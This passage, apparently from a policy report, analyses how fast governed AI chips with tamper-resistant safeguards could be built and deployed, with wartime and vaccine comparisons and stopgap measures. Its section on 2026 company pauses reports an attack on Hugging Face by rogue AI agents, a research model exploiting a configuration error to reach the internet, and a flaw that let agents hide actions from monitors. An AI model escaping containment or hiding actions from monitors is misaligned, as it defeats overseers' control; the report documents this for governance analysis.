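Firmware can avoid the replacement stage because it runs on existing chips. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if either firmware or a retrofitted device is easy to integrate. Deployment would still be 9 to 33 months late in the illustrative crisis, but a version finished beforehand could spread much faster than new hardware.

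Only the manufacturer can sign a firmware update, and chip owners who did not want a licence requirement could refuse to install the update. Firmware therefore works best on chips that have not yet been sold, or at sites where inspectors can check the installed version. CNAS proposed starting with planned exports to countries where smugglers were likely to divert the chips. A foreign government would also have the problem of confirming what proprietary firmware does.

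### An added processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose the guarantee processor as part of a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). The design puts the checks in a separate component that outsiders can audit more easily than a whole GPU. The component could be part of a new chip, sit beside it or replace a part of the server.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part for outside developers to replace is the network interface controller, the card through which an accelerator exchanges data with the wider cluster. A guarantee processor placed there could inspect and block data passing through, so it would not have to rely on the accelerator's reports of its own work. Data centre operators already have some choice over this card, and Amazon uses its own version in Nvidia racks.

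The accelerators would count the operations behind a trained model by attaching a log to the data they exchange. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The proposed log keeps a separate count for each accelerator, so A correctly gets 3,000.

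The guarantee processor would also spot-check calculations. Ideally, it could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take about half a percent of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take more, about 3% of the H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

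The enclosure protects these components from physical attack. Its walls could contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Sensors would then erase the secret keys or destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging large capacitors into it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the main power is off.

Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades, but AI chips are harder to seal. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Technicians also need to replace failed parts. Designers could seal a whole rack and include spare chips, but an attacker who opened the enclosure would reach many accelerators.

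How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement. If inspectors visit regularly, an enclosure that shows visible damage after tampering may be enough. Petrie and Aarne think researchers could have such an enclosure ready within one to three years. If the chip must keep enforcing a rule after its owner expels the inspectors, it must disable itself before tampering succeeds.

No publicly known attack has broken any of the four commercial devices that held the highest US government rating for physical protection in April 2025. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures. But Ansari argues that a laboratory that may be able to open a few chips could not plausibly open thousands. Ansari worries more about a government inserting a back door at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

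Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to fit processors from three manufacturers and accept a result only if two of the processors agree. Both precautions add work to the design or testing stage, so an agreement between rivals could need a longer lead time than a domestic rule enforced with the same basic mechanism.

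### Security blocks throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes security blocks that would each control a simple but necessary part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. When the chip powers on, every block would have a usage allowance of zero, so the part it controls would not work.

To get an allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it out. A regulator or another authorised party returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. Because the number is different each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

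An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Voltage glitching would be much harder than it is against firmware, because the blocks could make their checks at different, random times. In the main design, the chip holds only a public key, which can check a licence but not create one, so stealing it would not help.

The paper mainly considers a hypothetical attacker: a secret non-state project with $1 billion and expert staff. The safeguards should stop it from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, so the attacker could spend up to $100,000 on each chip. A more ambitious aim is to resist a government that openly tries to unlock its chips.

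Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 looks tight, because defences against glitching and against leaks through power use also take up space. Even if each block needed five times as many, the total would be 2.5% of the chip's transistors. That might be acceptable for a treaty, but it would be expensive across all the AI chips the world makes.

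The blocks would be harder to correct than firmware. A fault in their design could stop legitimate customers from using their chips, and placing thousands of blocks on each chip would complicate its layout. The public keys would be part of the circuit, so governments would have to choose before tape-out who could issue licences. Any later change that needed new keys would have to wait for new chips. With FlexHEG, a firmware update could transfer authority if the current authorities approved.

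| | Firmware | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | None | A guarantee processor and an enclosure | Thousands of blocks in each new chip |
| Chips it can reach | Existing and new | New, or existing if engineers can retrofit it | New only |
| Attackers it suits | Mainly commercial | Non-state groups, and governments under inspection | A well-funded secret project, and perhaps governments |
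| Estimated lead time | 2–4 years if easy to integrate | 2–4 years as an easy retrofit, 3.7–7.9 years if built in | Probably 3.7–7.9 years, as for other built-in changes |

These designs could be introduced in stages. CNAS recommended starting with firmware, moving to tamper-evident hardware and then working towards chips that need fewer inspections. A government facing a crisis could use whichever stage was ready. But if a design needs new silicon, progress on firmware would not shorten the time it takes to replace existing chips.

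### What has been built since 2024

The flexHEG researchers once hoped to move much faster. The August 2024 version of their memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. It rated the parts between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, and the researchers wanted each to reach at least 7.

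*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), a longer interim report from that month, described a proof of concept then under construction. It used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. According to Petrie and Aarne, by April 2025 there was also a prototype that monitored an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail.

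Neither device was the complete, secure system the memo described. A year later, Ansari still rated flexHEG as level 2 or 3 technology. This suggests the forecast was too optimistic, though Ansari reviewed published work and could have missed an unpublished prototype. The forecast also depended on a consolidated effort, so a missed date would not show that the engineering was impossible.

More progress has come from commercial security products. In 2025, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing records of AI training that used security keys in existing processors to sign the software and data involved. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that current hardware can protect a model's weights without special governance chips, but that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

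Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres of the late 2020s. That date is unrealistic for a built-in version, because they estimated that even if chipmakers had started in April 2025, the new chips would not have displaced the old ones before about the end of 2028. Nvidia has since begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, so a built-in feature begun now would have to wait for a later design.

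### How fast new chips replace old ones

Replacement can be surprisingly quick when the world is buying far more chips each year. Let S be the installed base on the day when every new chip becomes governed, measured in computing power. If the total grows by a factor g each year, it will be S × g^t after t years. If nobody retires an old chip, S of that total will still be ungoverned. The ungoverned share is therefore S / (S × g^t), or g^−t, and the governed share is

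1 − g^−t.

If owners do retire old chips, the governed share will be higher.

According to Epoch AI, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The formula needs the growth of the whole installed base, which is slightly different. Epoch AI estimates that the base tripled in 2025. It passed 15 million H100 equivalents by early January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (An H100 equivalent is an amount of computing power equal to that of one H100.)

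By these figures, the world added about 10 million H100 equivalents in 2025. If additions grew 2.5-fold each year, they would be 25 million in 2026 and 62.5 million in 2027. The installed base would rise from 15 million to 40 million and then to 102.5 million, growing by factors of about 2.7 and 2.6. The base's annual growth factor therefore approaches that of additions, so 2.5 is a reasonable, slightly cautious value for g.

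| Yearly growth factor of the installed base | Governed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% | 4.2 years |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 5.0 years |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 11.4 years |
| 1 (no growth) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never |

At the current growth rate, about 97% of the world's AI computing power would be governed after the four years of deployment that Ansari cites. After Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years, the share would be 89% to 96%, assuming the slightly slower growth they report for Nvidia's chips, a factor of 2.3 a year.

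The lead time therefore depends heavily on the governed share that a treaty requires. Reaching 84% would take 42 months, including 18 months of development, and the chips would be 27 months late in the illustrative crisis instead of 51. Reaching 99% would take 78 months, and the chips would be 63 months late. At this growth rate, each tenfold cut in the ungoverned share adds about two and a half years.

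The formula also assumes that every manufacturer takes part from the first day. If only 80% of new computing power were governed, perhaps because Chinese chipmakers stayed out, the governed share after three years would be 75% instead of 94%, and it could never exceed 80%. Standardisation between states could therefore matter more than another year of growth.

### What the old chips could still train

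A high governed share can be misleading because older, ungoverned chips can stay in use. If governed production began in January 2027, when 40 million H100 equivalents of ungoverned chips were already installed, 94% of the world's computing power would be governed three years later. There would still be 40 million ungoverned H100 equivalents, unless owners had retired some of them.

A secret project would need only a small part of that. One percent would be 400,000 H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in the world had about 300,000 in June 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 400,000 of them would take about 72 days to perform 10^27 operations, which is a hundred times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

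Better algorithms would make the old, ungoverned chips more useful over time. If training became three times more efficient each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, then after three years the same result would take less than three days of computing. The ungoverned chips would therefore pose a greater threat even as the number of governed chips grew.

Petrie and Aarne instead ask whether old chips are still useful for frontier development. This test makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival from catching up, because a country with only old chips would fall further behind as everyone else's computing power grew. It makes much less sense if the aim is to stop anyone from building a system above a fixed level of danger, because the number of ungoverned chips then matters more than their share.

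Registering chip owners and retrofitting the largest existing sites would both make it harder to gather 400,000 H100 equivalents in secret. Governments could also require owners to scrap their old chips or hand them over. Without measures like these, a treaty that relied on governed chips could leave enough old chips for a very large training run outside its control for years.

### If chip production stops

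Fast replacement depends on growth in chip production, which a pause might end. If governments halted all production of AI chips one year after governed chips went on sale, the governed share would stay at 60%, and the other 40% would remain ungoverned until owners retired it. If production stopped before governed chips were ready, the governed share would be zero.

A treaty could have a similar effect without banning production, because some companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could no longer train larger models. At a growth factor of 1.5, the governed share after three years would be 70% instead of 94%. The four-year deployment estimate may therefore be too short for the situation in which leaders want governed chips.

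One solution would be to keep the factories running but allow a new governed chip into service only when its buyer gave up an equal amount of old computing power. At the projected 2026 rate of 25 million H100 equivalents a year, replacing a base of 40 million would take about 19 months. Owners would have to give up working hardware they had bought recently, and governments would have to verify that it had been destroyed. The factories would also need a finished design before the exchange began.

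## How far wartime or pandemic urgency could shorten the work

The 66-month lead time assumes serious work by chip companies, but not an emergency effort by governments. In past emergencies, governments have obtained new vaccines and weapons far faster than usual. A similar effort might replace the world's AI chips with governed ones in about 37 months if nothing went badly wrong. Most of the time saved would come from making owners give up their old chips sooner. Design and testing would be harder to speed up unless engineers had done much of the work before the crisis.

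### The COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccine reached Americans faster than any previous vaccine. The US drug regulator authorised it for emergency use on 11 December 2020 (FDA, 2020), 336 days after researchers released the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January.

Much of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines came from shortening the gaps between trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the federal vaccine programme, explains that companies usually finish one phase of human trials before paying for the next, because later phases are expensive and the vaccine may fail. In 2020 they ran the phases at the same time. One company took three weeks to review its second-phase results and start moving to the third phase, which might normally have taken six months.

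Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and in some cases the government carried the financial risk. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and it backed six vaccines based on three technologies in case some failed.

The regulator accepted less evidence than usual on some points. An application for a full licence typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, whereas the first two authorisations relied on a median of about two months. But every company tested its vaccine on a small group before starting a trial with thousands of people.

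Production was harder to accelerate. The programme aimed to produce 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021, and companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. According to GAO, too few facilities could fill vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

The 336-day figure also excludes the earlier research that made that speed possible. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes the development of Moderna's vaccine. The researchers settled on its main ingredient within 24 hours of seeing the sequence, production for human trials began within five days, and the first trial began on day 66. They could move that fast because they had already studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and had found two small changes that hold its spike protein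 in the right shape for a vaccine. They made the same two changes to the new virus's protein without waiting for further experiments.

The vaccine's delivery method, mRNA, was older still. Scientists first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people in 2013. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues traced $337 million of directly related American public spending from 1985 to 2019 (*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, 2023). By March 2022 the government had spent $31.9 billion, mostly to buy doses, and the spending through 2019 made up about 1% of that total.

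Governed chips have had much less preparation than the COVID-19 vaccines had. Operation Warp Speed chose vaccines that already had robust animal data or early human data and could enter large trials within months. The flexHEG design was still at an early stage in April 2026 and would probably have failed an equivalent test. The closest counterpart to the MERS work would be a security processor that engineers had already built and tested against attacks on an older accelerator, then adapted to the current one when the crisis came.

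### The proximity fuze

The wartime programme to develop the proximity fuze is a closer comparison, because its engineers had to invent an electronic device and then mass-produce it. The fuze was a small radio set inside an artillery shell. It sent out radio waves and exploded the shell when the reflections showed an aircraft within about 70 feet.

According to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history from the laboratory that led the work, the American project began in mid-August 1940. A complete fuze first worked in a test firing in September 1941, about 13 months later. Redesign, testing, manufacturing and training took another 16 months before an American ship used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese aircraft on 5 January 1943. The project took almost 29 months to reach its first success in combat, even though the US Navy gave it top priority.

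The Navy also placed the first production contracts, worth $85 million, before anyone had used the fuze in combat. Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History of the VT*, puts the eventual cost at $1 billion for 22 million fuzes, with 112 companies taking part. Factories made about 500 a day in September 1942 and more than 40,000 a day by the end of 1944.

The programme's managers could not tell in advance which designs would suit mass production, so if the Navy had chosen only one company in 1940, it would probably have chosen wrongly. Five companies developed vacuum tubes tough enough to survive being fired from a gun, and all five designs worked in successful fuzes. But one company never got beyond laboratory production, and two others never exceeded 4,000 and 20,000 tubes a day. A fourth made two million tubes of such uneven quality that the programme set them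 aside. The fifth became the main supplier, making 260,000 a day.

The Navy could accept a fuze that often failed. Kolakowski reports that about 70% of the pilot production fuzes worked in tests. At that rate, if a gun crew fires four shells and the fuzes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3^4, or over 99%. A design flaw in a governed chip, however, would be present in every copy, so an attacker who learned to unlock one could probably unlock the rest, and adding more chips would give no protection.

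However, the engineers did not relax every standard. They allowed no more than one shell in a million to explode as it left the gun, because such an explosion could kill the crew. They redistilled even the purest mercury they could buy for the safety switch. An emergency chip programme might similarly accept a chip that ran 10% slower than planned, but not one whose secret keys an attacker could extract.

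Secrecy protected the fuze in a way that would not work for chips. Military leaders feared that an enemy who recovered an unexploded shell would copy the fuze or learn to jam it, so they first used it at sea. According to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, they did not approve its use against land targets on the European continent until October 1944. A governed chip would have to go straight into the data centres of the people most likely to attack it. A rival government would probably also insist on seeing the design before agreeing to use the chip.

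### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's response to US export controls is the closest evidence of how quickly a leading chip company can change a product under government pressure. In late August 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the company's A100 accelerator to China, and broader rules followed in early October. Mainland China was an important market, accounting for 26% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2022 financial year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022).

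On 7 November Nvidia announced a replacement, the A800, and said production had begun in the third quarter. Production therefore started within about five weeks of the August restriction if the company meant the calendar quarter, or within about nine weeks if it meant its financial quarter, which ended on 30 October. Both periods are too short to design and manufacture a new accelerator from scratch.

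The specifications also suggest that the A800 was an existing chip with a limit added. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that the speed of the connections between chips fell from 600 gigabytes a second, the export threshold, to 400, while the other main specifications barely changed. Nvidia claimed that the new chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to Caixin's *Nvidia to Sell New Chip in China It Says Meets U.S. Export Ban* (2022).

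Nvidia later made two more chips for China in a similar way. In March 2023, about five months after the October 2022 rules, it confirmed the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower connections. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover the A800 and H800. Within weeks, the press reported on a third chip, the H20, and Nvidia was reportedly taking orders from Chinese distributors by early February 2024. The H20 kept the H100's general architecture and fast connections, but had only about 15% of the H100's peak speed on a common type of AI arithmetic.

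All three chips appear to be existing designs with reduced performance. They show that Nvidia can restrict a product within two to six months when it would otherwise lose a large market. They are weak evidence of how quickly new security hardware could be developed, because disabling part of a working chip is much easier than adding a function that the owner cannot disable.

A company can also comply with a rule quickly without achieving the rule's purpose. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that had complied with US export rules. Washington took a year to close the gap in those rules. In a crisis, governments could ask for a chip like the A800 but with much slower connections to other chips, which would make it poor at large training runs. But a large model often needs several closely connected chips just to answer users, so engineers could not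 remove the connections entirely. The limit would also apply only to new chips.

### What money and authority could speed up

Governments could write the specification quickly if they adopted a published design and accepted the risk of choosing the wrong rule. They could then pay for several designs at once, as the Navy did with vacuum tubes. If each of three teams had a 50% chance of producing a secure chip, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. In practice the chance would be lower, because teams often make the same mistakes.

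The small number of experienced people, barely 50 by the Institute for Progress's count, would limit how many teams could start. Many more engineers at chip companies could help, but they would need time to learn the problem. Even in wartime, the fuze laboratory took about two years to grow from 100 staff to 700.

AI tools could make up for some of the shortage. In 2021, Google researchers reported that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months. Other researchers dispute how well the system compares with conventional software. General-purpose AI models can also write circuit descriptions and tests for them. Leading chip companies publish little about their design schedules, so it is hard to judge how much these tools had shortened whole projects by 2026.

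Faster design would have a limited effect. In the earlier hypothetical 36-month schedule, design and verification took 15 months. If AI cut that to five, the total would fall to 26 months, and even if AI did the work instantly, 21 months would remain. Governments might also hesitate to use AI for this. After an attack by rogue AI agents, they would have reason to distrust a chip that a similar model had designed to restrain its successors, and Beijing would be especially wary of a design from an American model. The same tools would help attackers look for flaws in the chip. They could also speed up AI research, which would leave governments with less warning time.

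Factory managers can move an urgent batch to the front of the queue at every machine. The US Defense Production Act lets officials demand this kind of priority, and GAO found that they had used it for 18 vaccine supply contracts by December 2020. Priority doesn't add capacity, so a vaccine order could delay production of another medicine. Such delays would matter less for chips, because they would mostly affect ordinary AI accelerators, which a government trying to pause AI might want to delay anyway.

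The act's priority orders have no direct legal force in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Washington would need Taiwan's cooperation, or it could pressure the chip designers instead. The A800 suggests that threatening a company's sales can work quickly.

Governments could also order governed chips before testers had approved them, as they did with vaccines, so that factories could start volume production during the tests. The orders would also keep factories busy if a pause on training reduced demand for new chips.

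### Steps that are hard to shorten

Factories need time to build a chip however much a government pays. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of processing steps, mostly one after another, and production typically takes around three months before packaging and final checks. Giving a chip priority removes the waiting between steps, but each step still takes time. Engineers can simulate the circuits beforehand, but they cannot measure how a real chip responds to voltage attacks until they have one.

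Security testing is also hard to compress, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a flaw. Vaccine researchers could get an answer sooner by enrolling more volunteers. Hiring more testers also helps, but ten teams that try the same familiar methods for a month may miss what one good team would find in a year. The best way to save time is to start testing on prototypes and simulations while the design is unfinished, though testers still have to attack the final chip.

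Agreement between rivals is the least predictable step. In 1940 Britain gave the United States its military research, including blueprints and prototypes for fuzes, in return for access to American factories. The two governments had a common enemy and little reason to suspect the designs. Chinese and American leaders might approve a shared chip in a single meeting, but each side's engineers would then want to check it for back doors, which they could do during the security testing. If the Chinese team demanded a change to the finished circuits, however, the delay would be as long as one caused by a serious flaw.

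One shared design might not be enough for all AI chips. By the end of World War II, American and British forces needed 30 models of the proximity fuze for their different guns, and engineers could not make them just by resizing one design. Chinese and American accelerators would likewise need separate versions of a built-in security processor, each with its own tests.

### A compressed timetable

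The durations below are hypothetical, and they assume a decision to build a governed chip as an emergency project with no head start.

| Stage | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 months | Both governments accept one published design with few changes |
| Design and verification | 8 months | Several teams use AI tools to add a security processor to an existing accelerator |
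| Tape-out and fabrication | 4 months | The factory gives the chip priority at every step |
| Security testing | 4 months | Testers have already spent months attacking prototypes |
| Start of volume production | No extra time | Factories start production at public expense when testing begins |

The total is 18 months, half the earlier hypothetical schedule. But that is also the low end of the CNAS range, which is already used in the 66-month lead time. Emergency powers would therefore make that optimistic figure more believable without reducing it.

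The larger saving is in deployment. With the exchange of old chips for new ones described earlier, deployment would take about 19 months instead of 48, and the total lead time would be 37 months. These times would be the same for a larger installed base if production had grown in proportion.

Governments could shorten this further by replacing the frontier laboratories' chips first. If those laboratories used a quarter of the world's AI computing power, the replacement would take about five months. The next table compares these results with the 15 months governments have left to act in the illustrative crisis.

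| Starting point | All chips replaced | Frontier quarter replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No design, and no serious flaw appears | 37 months (22 late) | 23 months (8 late) |
| No design, and testers find one flaw in the circuits | 47 months (32 late) | 33 months (18 late) |
| No design, and a year of talks before work begins | 49 months (34 late) | 35 months (20 late) |
| A finished and tested design | 23 months (8 late) | 9 months (6 early) |

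A flaw adds ten months because engineers need two months to correct the circuits, four to make new chips and four to test them. Once the design is finished, the first production batch still takes four months.

Only one of the eight results is on time, and it requires a finished design and a narrow agreement. It also assumes that owners hand over working chips without a long legal fight, that Taiwan cooperates, and that someone monitors the other three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in the meantime. Even so, finishing the design beforehand saves 14 months in the best case and more if something goes wrong. That is a strong argument for the research programme that the Institute for Progress proposes, which would cost a small fraction of what an emergency would.

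### Why haste could backfire

A government with 15 months left would be tempted to skip the four months of security testing. If volume production began as soon as the design was ready, the whole installed base could be governed after 33 months instead of 37, but someone might then find a flaw that could only be fixed by making new chips.

Suppose that happens just as the rollout ends. Correcting and testing the chip would take ten months and replacing all the faulty ones another 19, so the world would have secure chips after 62 months. If testers had found the flaw before the rollout, the work would have taken 47 months. Skipping the tests saves four months if the chip is sound and loses 15 if it is not. On average, skipping them loses time if the chance of a serious flaw is above 4/19, or about one in five. For a new security device that engineers designed in eight months, the chance could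 easily be higher.

Testing while factories are already producing chips has a smaller drawback. If the chips failed the tests, manufacturers might have to scrap or rework four months of production, which is more than eight million H100 equivalents at the projected 2026 rate. Selling the failed chips as ordinary ones would worsen the problem governments were trying to solve. Operation Warp Speed accepted a similar risk of waste, which was reasonable because nobody had to use the doses from a failed vaccine.

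This arithmetic also assumes that everyone learns of the flaw at once. With vaccines, doctors and patients had good reason to report problems. By January 2021, the American reporting system had detected about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's, and officials could warn people at risk. But a government that discovered how to unlock a governed chip would have strong reason to keep it secret. Routine sampling might not reveal the flaw either. The Navy tested samples from each batch of fuzes, a good way to find manufacturing faults, but a chip with a design flaw could pass every routine check because it would work as its designers intended.

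Meanwhile, the other side might have sent its inspectors home because it trusted the chips. A treaty that relied on hardware developed in a hurry would be safer if the inspectors stayed and the governments kept their other ways of detecting large training runs, at least until independent attackers had spent a year or two trying to break the chips.

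## What governments could do at once without governed chips

In the emergency timetable, engineers replace the world's AI chips 22 months too late if they start from nothing and eight months too late if they already have a tested design. With ordinary deployment, the delay is 51 months. Governments would have to rely on blunt measures in the meantime, so a lot depends on how much time those measures could gain.

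The table lists seven measures, roughly in the order they could take effect. Coercion comes last because leaders would presumably try it only when the others had failed. Most entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Who could order it | Time to effect | Computing power reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company pause | The company's executives | Hours to days | Some or all of one company's projects |
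| Order to stop training | A government with legal power over the developer | Days, or many months if it needs a new law | Known developers in one country |
| Freeze on chip shipments | Export-control agencies, mainly the US Commerce Department | Days | New chips only |
| Cutting power or networks | Governments, through utilities and network operators | Hours to days after the decision | Any site they can find, except those with their own generators |
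| Gathering chips into inspected sites | National governments, with a treaty to admit foreign inspectors | Weeks for the largest sites, a year or more for the rest | 98.5% of chips on Plan A's estimate |
| Halting chip production | Taiwan above all, with the United States, South Korea and China | Days to stop new work, about three months to clear chips in progress | New chips only |
| Coercion or sabotage | Rival heads of government | Days to months | The sites they target |

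### The company pauses of 2026

Voluntary pauses were the only measure for stopping AI development itself that had a real trial in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that this pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

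OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Except for safety work, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teams of AI agents spent part of the pause trying to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which engineers then fixed.

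The public heard about the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 23 October. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

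On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and more confidence that the model would behave as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following.

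This pause also exempted smaller research runs, which would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic promised to extend the delay if security was still unsatisfactory in January. It also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a new model, it would not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

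Nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the real one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic did not pause sales, and it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

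A company can therefore stop within days, but it can restart just as quickly and without anyone's permission. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also limits what a lone pause can achieve, because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, no company can slow the others. If the leader is one month ahead and stops for six weeks, the frontier stands still for a month, until a rival catches up. If the second-place company stops, the frontier does not slow at all.

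### Orders to stop training

A government could order all the companies in its country to stop at the same time, if it had the power to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of existing rules, lists no stop provision in the White House Accord. It also notes that the American order on voluntary access to new models expressly disclaims any licensing or permit requirement. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop producing illegal content, but this requirement applies to a model's output to users, not to training.

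The FRONTIER Act would create such a power, but it was still a bill in early December. Until something like it passes, a president would probably have to stretch emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the companies could sue. China's leaders would face fewer legal obstacles at home.

The simplest order would require companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. AI Futures Project, which describes this order in *How to pace the US frontier*, sees it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training could resume.

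Such an order would spare customers and preserve the companies' income, so it could last longer than a shutdown. But a rival government would find it much harder to check, because the chips keep running. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three measures, any one of which might give enough confidence in compliance: inspectors could account for more than 95% of all computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute enough outputs to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic available for smuggling data out. Its author knows of no prototype that has achieved any of these.

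Developers routinely save copies of a model during training so that a hardware failure does not ruin months of work. If a government ordered a run to stop and the order later collapsed, the developer could resume from the latest copy within hours.

### Shipments, power and networks

The US government can freeze chip exports quickly, as it showed in August 2022, when its restriction on Nvidia's A100 took effect immediately. But an export freeze covers only sales abroad, so if American data centres bought the chips instead, the world's total computing power would grow as fast as before.

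A freeze on all deliveries would do more. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the world would add 62.5 million H100 equivalents in 2027, so a six-month freeze would keep about 31 million out of service. But the 40 million already installed in January would keep running, and even 1% of them could complete a very large training run within a few months. A freeze would therefore do little to limit the models companies could train that year.

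Cutting the power would stop those chips too. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the power consumption of one H100 to that of an average home. A site with 50,000 H100s draws as much power as a medium or large town. Satellites could check whether a site had stopped giving off heat, so a power cut is probably the easiest measure for a rival to confirm. Some data centres have their own gas turbines or diesel generators, so officials would have to enter those sites or cut off their fuel.

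A shutdown would be costly, though, because the chips also run the AI services that businesses and public agencies use every day. If one H100's worth of computing rents for $2 an hour, shutting down the equivalent of 40 million H100s would cost 40 million × $2 × 24, or about $1.9 billion a day in lost rent alone. A government might accept that for a few days after a catastrophe, but it is hard to imagine one accepting it for 22 months.

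Disconnecting a data centre from outside networks costs training companies less, but it is also less useful against them. It would have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a training run inside one building could continue, because it exchanges data over internal cables, while the site's customers would lose service.

### The MIRI agreement

Governments would need inspectors on site with the chips to stop training while keeping inference running for years. The most complete plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The paper describes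 a coalition led by the United States and China.

The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This limit is strict by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as many operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. No one could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities but hardly any individuals.

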